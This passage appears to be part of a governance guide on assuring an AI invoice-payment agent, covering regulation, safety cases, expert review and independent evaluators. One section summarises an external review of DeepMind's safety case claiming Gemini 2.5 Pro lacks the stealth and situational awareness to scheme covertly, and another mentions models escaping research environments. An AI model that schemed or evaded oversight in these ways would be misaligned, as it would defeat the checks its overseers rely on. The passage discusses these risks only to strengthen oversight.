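The EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which is binding, requires an investment firm that trades by algorithm to validate its trading algorithms and systems, its governance and its continuity arrangements every year. The risk function writes the validation report, internal audit audits it if the firm has an internal audit function, and senior management approves it. The firm must then correct any deficiencies. It must also test an algorithm before deploying it or substantially updating it.

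The two requirements catch different problems. A yearly review can pick up gradual changes that nobody thought of as changes, such as a growing number of suppliers who bill in euros. But it is too slow to catch a faulty release. Knight's bad installation caused the loss less than a week after it was made.

American law lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. A manufacturer of a device that contains AI can submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, what results would be good enough, and what risks the changes bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The FDA's power to authorise plans comes from statute, while its detailed recommendations on their contents are guidance.

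The committee's advance approval of an upgrade to the invoice agent could take the same form:

```
change covered     a newer model from the same vendor
must not change    tools, logins, payment policy, £10,000 limit
tests              the full case library and the statistical tests
pass mark          no missed approval, no payment to a wrong account
who confirms       the chief risk officer
if a test fails    the old configuration stays in use
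not covered        a new vendor, a new tool, a higher limit
```

The comparison with medical devices is imperfect, though, because a manufacturer that retrains its own software knows what it is changing and can describe the likely effects. A company that buys access to a model may know little more than the new version's name, so its plan has to depend almost entirely on the tests. The plan also cannot authorise an unannounced change, because the company could not have run the tests before the change took effect.

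### Guidance for American banks

No binding American rule yet specifies what evidence banks must have for an AI agent's controls. On 17 April 2026, the three federal banking regulators updated their guidance on model risk, which covers the quantitative models banks use for purposes such as lending and fraud detection. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the regulators have said they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it, as Quartz (2026) reports. It excludes generative and agentic AI, about which the regulators plan to request information from banks.

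American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* warns banks that the risks are still theirs. Another opinion article in American Banker accepts that the old framework fitted language models badly but objects that regulators removed it without a replacement. It predicts that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results. That seems likely, because a bank's general duty to operate safely does not depend on model guidance.

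In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin introducing a framework for examiners to use when reviewing how banks use AI. "Super intelligence" is the government's new name for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary AI systems. It creates no requirements. Banks are not expected to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026).

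The framework has sixteen components in six groups. One group, called Assurance, concerns evidence that an agent's controls continue to work. The OCC places four components in it:

- testing
- documentation and auditability
- third-party and vendor risk
- internal audit and independent challenge

Including vendors on this list makes sense because a bank can have excellent evidence about its own controls and still know very little about the model behind them.

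The other groups cover much of what an assurance case needs. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that, before deployment and after a material change, a bank may document an agent's purpose, the data and systems it can reach, what it can do, and when someone should review or suspend it. Monitoring may cover rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance. Banks may adapt their usual model checks for systems that give varying answers or that a vendor updates continuously.

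Under the framework, a bank may rank its agents by what they could do and how much a person oversees them, rather than by how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. By this reasoning, the invoice agent deserves close attention even if its model is unremarkable. The OCC also does not require a separate risk appetite for AI. The invoice company could likewise keep the £10,000 limit among its ordinary payment limits, where directors already expect to find it.

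Most of the framework's suggestions are things that a bank "may" or "could" do. A committee can turn them into good questions for management, but the framework gives no minimum number of tests or maximum failure rate, so the committee still has to choose those figures itself.

### Singapore and the European Union

Singapore's government published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and separate from the central bank's guidelines for financial institutions. Its four parts are assessing and limiting risks in advance, keeping people meaningfully accountable, applying technical controls and processes, and enabling users to act responsibly. The first part includes restricting which tools and systems an agent can reach, which Koch also recommends.

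The EU's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that screens job applicants or assesses an individual's creditworthiness. Paying suppliers is not on the list, so the invoice agent probably falls outside these duties. If the company used the same agent to sort job applications, they could apply.

Two of the duties for high-risk systems concern evidence. The first is logging: the system must be able to record events automatically, and a company that uses it must keep the logs that are under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum is too short for a yearly audit, because by December the company could already have lawfully deleted the record of a decision made in March.

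The second concerns substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. A change made after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system can also take on the provider's duties. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes that the provider determined and documented at the start do not count as substantial modifications, which is close to the FDA's approach. Whether a new underlying model counts will therefore depend partly on what the provider documented beforehand.

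The Act originally applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. A company with a high-risk agent should confirm which date applies before telling its committee that a duty is in force.

### Safety cases and safety reviews at OpenAI

Some AI developers are starting to use assurance cases for their own models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would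 be hard.

On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to public release. A model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. The reviews cover the model and its safeguards, as the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

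These reviews are company policy, which OpenAI designed and can change. A customer can't enforce them unless a contract includes them. A published safety case would go further by giving outside assessors a specific written argument to challenge.

A safety case for OpenAI's training runs would provide very little support for the invoice agent, though. It would concern dangers such as a model escaping from a research environment, and it would depend on safeguards inside OpenAI. RobotCorp's team had the same difficulty with Google DeepMind's safety case. The invoice company could more usefully ask its vendor which model versions a published safety case covers, which safeguards the customer must provide, and whether the case still applies after the model is updated.

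## Expert review and the committee's own understanding

The committee will receive most of the evidence for the invoice agent as someone's opinion of it. An engineer reports that the solver found no counterexample, an auditor reports that the replay matched, and a vendor says its new model is safe. Directors who can't read code have to decide how much to trust each opinion.

### When an expert's opinion counts as evidence

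Kemeny and Oppenheim's measure, which compares how likely a result is when a claim is true and when it is false, can score a reviewer's approval as well as a test result. Suppose a reviewer approves 95% of correct control code and 10% of faulty code. Her approval scores (0.95 − 0.10) / (0.95 + 0.10), or 0.81. She might instead approve 80% of faulty code, perhaps because she skims it or doesn't want to delay a colleague's project. Her approval would then score only 0.09, but the committee would receive the same signed page.

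A committee will rarely know these percentages, but it can ask about the things that affect them: whether the reviewer read the code itself or a summary of it, whether she has ever refused an approval, what she would lose by refusing, and whether someone else could repeat her check.

Barrett and colleagues allow a decision-maker to rely on experts if the decision-maker knows what part the experts' work plays in the case and can defend trusting them. They call this warranted deference, as opposed to direct grasp, where the decision-maker can reconstruct the argument personally. A director could defer to experts on the solver if she knows that it checks every possible request, that its result depends on each supplier's total being correct, and that internal audit has rerun it.

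Deference becomes weaker when it passes through a chain of people. Barrett and colleagues describe a chief executive who relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. They leave open how the chief executive could justify this reliance. At the invoice company, the chief risk officer might rely on the head of engineering, who relies on the engineer who wrote the policy. The committee would then have endorsements from three people, but only the engineer who wrote the code would have read it.

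### What the committee has to understand itself

A good safety case used to be fair evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Barrett and colleagues worry that this no longer holds, because AI can now produce a coherent case that nobody understands. They therefore want each decision-maker to write a Personal Understanding Statement. This is a small assurance case that covers four objects, and its top claim is that the person understands enough to make the particular decision.

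| Object to understand | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| The safety justification | Why the five claims support the top claim, and what evidence each one has |
| The system in its context | What the model, gateway, totals program and bank each do, and who can change them |
| The decision | What the company gains, what it loses if the committee is wrong, and who answers for it |
| The choice of decision | Why the agent should make payments, when it could prepare them for staff to release |

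The last object works as a gate. A director could understand the other three perfectly and still be answering the wrong question.

The decision-maker shows understanding of each object by being able to *explain* it in plain words, *reason* from the evidence to the claim, *predict* what a change would do, *challenge* the case with plausible defeaters, and *revise* it when something fails. Barrett and colleagues suspect that prediction will be particularly important.

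The statement also includes a register of what the person does not understand. Each entry records how far the person grasps the item and whether the decision depends on grasping it. A director's register for the invoice agent might include these entries:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on grasping it? | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the solver searches for a counterexample | Its role only | No, only on its result | Record it |
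| Which payments the totals program counts | Partial | Yes | Get an explanation, defer to a named expert with reasons, or don't decide |

Vague unease also belongs in the statement. The director investigates it, and if the investigation doesn't resolve it, it becomes a defeater in the case.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on the robotics company's coding agent and sketched how it would apply to the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligent AI. When team members drafted statements for the robotics case, they had to admit that they still didn't understand parts of an argument they had helped to build. That is encouraging, but the people trying the method included the person who developed it. The team also wrote tests of the five abilities but has not yet given them to anyone, so nobody knows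 whether a director who passes makes better decisions.

### Five questions about the invoice agent

A committee can use the idea without doing the paperwork. The questions below apply to the corrected control, which adds up each supplier's payments over 30 days.

| Ability | Question | A good answer | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain | What does the model decide, and what does the code decide? | The model picks the supplier and requests a payment. The code refers any payment that takes the supplier's total above £10,000. | "The AI follows our payment policy." |
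| Reason | The solver found no way round the limit. Why isn't that enough? | It checked only the policy. The agent might reach the bank by another route, or the total might be wrong. | "It is enough. It's a mathematical proof." |
| Predict | We paid a supplier £6,000 yesterday, and the agent requests another £6,000 today. What happens? | The control refers it, provided yesterday's payment is in the total. | "It goes through, because it's under £10,000." |
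| Challenge | How could a supplier still get £12,000 without a second approval? | It might be on our books under two names that nobody has linked. | "Only if someone hacked us." |
| Revise | The vendor retires the model in March. What evidence do we lose? | Every test of the model's behaviour. The solver's result still holds. | "None. The limit is in the code." |

The poor answers are wrong for different reasons. The director who expects the second £6,000 to go through is describing the control the company has replaced, and may have read an old paper. The one who thinks a new model changes nothing has forgotten that the committee accepted £20,000 for losses within the limit, a figure that depends on how well the model works.

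A director can also predict the control's decision correctly but misunderstand how it works. Suppose a director answers that the control will refer the second £6,000 payment "because the agent notices when someone splits an invoice". The prediction is right, but the director credits the model with a check that the code performs. A follow-up question about payments of £4,000 and £5,000 would reveal the misunderstanding. This director would expect a referral, but the control allows both payments because they total £9,000.

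Members should answer separately, in writing and without help from a chatbot, before they discuss the case. Barrett and colleagues propose, as one of their tests, defending the case without automated assistance. If most members get the same question wrong, management's paper is probably the cause and needs rewriting. Not every member has to answer every question well, but the committee should know who is relying on whom.

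### What outsiders found in Google DeepMind's safety case

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett tested how much outsiders can learn from a published argument. Each worked about a day a week for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its top claim before they started and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

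According to the safety case, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because doing so would require it to be both as stealthy as the most skilled humans and aware of its situation. DeepMind's tests indicated that it did not meet these requirements.

The published material left out much of what the reviewers needed. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold, which included any single incident with losses above $1 billion. They couldn't tell whether the case covered only the language model or also its tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind's staff or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide anything. Before a committee looks at the evidence in any case it receives, it should expect the case to settle these points.

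The reviewers also found missing steps in the argument. The need for exceptional stealth rests on a claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind described its support for this claim as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of analogy. They offered two counterexamples in which ordinary controls failed and nobody needed stealth. One was the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when a faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. The other was Knight Capital, whose loss of about $460 million falls below the reviewers' own threshold. That makes it a weak example, but CrowdStrike is enough to refute the claim as DeepMind stated it.

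The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing a clear argument, because they could not have found these gaps without it. Two of them also tried weighing the evidence with a measure of the same kind as Kemeny and Oppenheim's. They found that this forced them to examine the evidence from several angles, but that the results were not directly useful. A committee should likewise treat scores such as 0.81 and 0.09 as a prompt for questions about the reviewer.

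### Testing the reviewers

A list of the flaws reviewers found doesn't show how many they missed. The invoice company can estimate that number by planting flaws in a copy of its assurance case. For example, internal audit might delete a tool from the list of routes to the bank, or replace a test report with one from before the last model upgrade.

Suppose the committee plants 10 flaws in the case, and a reviewer finds 7 of them along with 14 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the 14 are about 70% of the total, so the case would have about 20 real flaws, 6 of them still undiscovered. This estimate is rough, because finding 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 35% to 93%, which would put the total between 15 and 40. Real flaws are also probably harder to find than planted ones, since the people who wrote the case overlooked them.

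Two reviewers who work separately can provide another estimate without any planted flaws. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so her 10 may be about half of all there are:

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

Together the two reviewers found 16 flaws, which leaves about 4 that neither found. But if both have the same training, they will tend to find and miss the same flaws, and the estimate of how many remain will be too low. An engineer and an accountant would therefore make a better pair than two engineers.

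The company can test whether reviewers should have AI help by giving a case with planted flaws to some reviewers who work alone and others who see a model's comments on it. A few of the comments should be convincing but mistaken, since Barrett and colleagues suggest testing decision-makers with plausible automated output that contains a logical flaw. A reviewer who accepts the mistaken comments adds very little to the model's assessment.

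### How independent outside evaluators are

Access and independence matter as much as skill, and in autumn 2026 two AI developers set terms on both for outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

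Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised access at the same level. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, covers Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The table compares three of the four arrangements. Apollo's terms come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

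| Term | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, past transcripts and safety case documents | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Time | Ongoing, by Anthropic's commitment | Six weeks | Four months |
| What the company may redact | Any non-public information, in METR's November assessment | May request redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information | May request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
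| Other limits on publication | | No results about models that only OpenAI uses | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the evaluator may disclose about the limits | Whether findings depended on redacted evidence | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether its restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions and refused attestations limit the conclusions |

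Anthropic gives reviewers more access, but readers may still see little of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know where they have to defer to METR.

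A reviewer with deeper access can examine more than the DeepMind team could. For an earlier review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines anticipated in the updated review.

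Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that none of this makes METR a real check. Some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and METR shares a research centre with some of those employees, as METR discloses. Anthropic can also withdraw METR's authority at any time. This last objection is the most serious because it would hold even if METR were completely honest.

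The invoice company's committee can avoid most of these difficulties because it has authority over management. It should appoint the outside reviewer itself, approve any dismissal, and receive the full report before management can edit it. One useful feature of OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce is that an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. The invoice company's committee should also ask the reviewer for tests that someone else can repeat. In the EconoTimes report, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, similarly argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

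### Approving single payments or answering for the whole process

The payment limit also relies on the judgement of the second person who approves a payment. Companies often present such approvals, known as a "human in the loop", as the main safeguard on an AI system. Supervisors have begun to question this. Alexander (2026) reports in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested in May that retaining overall accountability is more important.

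There are good reasons for their doubts. Checking all 50,000 payments a quarter would take five people, which removes much of the point of having an agent. Someone who sees payments one at a time is also likely to miss a pattern, such as an invoice split in two. And if the totals program is wrong, blaming the manager who approved a payment does not fix it. An executive accountable for the whole process has the authority and a reason to fix the program.

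An approver can stop a payment to a fraudster before it is made, but an accountable executive can't recall the money afterwards. Approvals also take little time if the company requires them only for large sums. About 240 invoices a quarter exceed £10,000, and approving them at three minutes each takes 12 hours. An approver who telephones the supplier may learn something that neither the model nor the code could access.

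The company can therefore combine human approval with controls written as code. The Financial Stability Board's June consultation, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), recommends matching human oversight to the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Board identifies six forms of oversight, including human approval of every decision and human intervention only for exceptions. For the invoice agent, people would approve payments above the limit, the code would handle the rest, and one named executive would be accountable for both.

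That executive should also answer for whether the approvals work. The agent's top claim requires only that a second person approves each large payment, so a manager who approves everything unread would satisfy it. The company can test the approvers by adding 20 faulty invoices, with payment disabled, to their queue over a year. If they approve 5 of the 20, they catch about three quarters of such faults.

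The test matters because the top claim doesn't cover payments above £10,000 that were wrongly approved. The claim limits only unapproved payments above £10,000 and losses from wrong payments at or below that amount. If a manager approves a fraudulent invoice for £14,200, the company loses the money and both parts of the claim are still true. The committee should also set a tolerated loss for wrongly approved payments.
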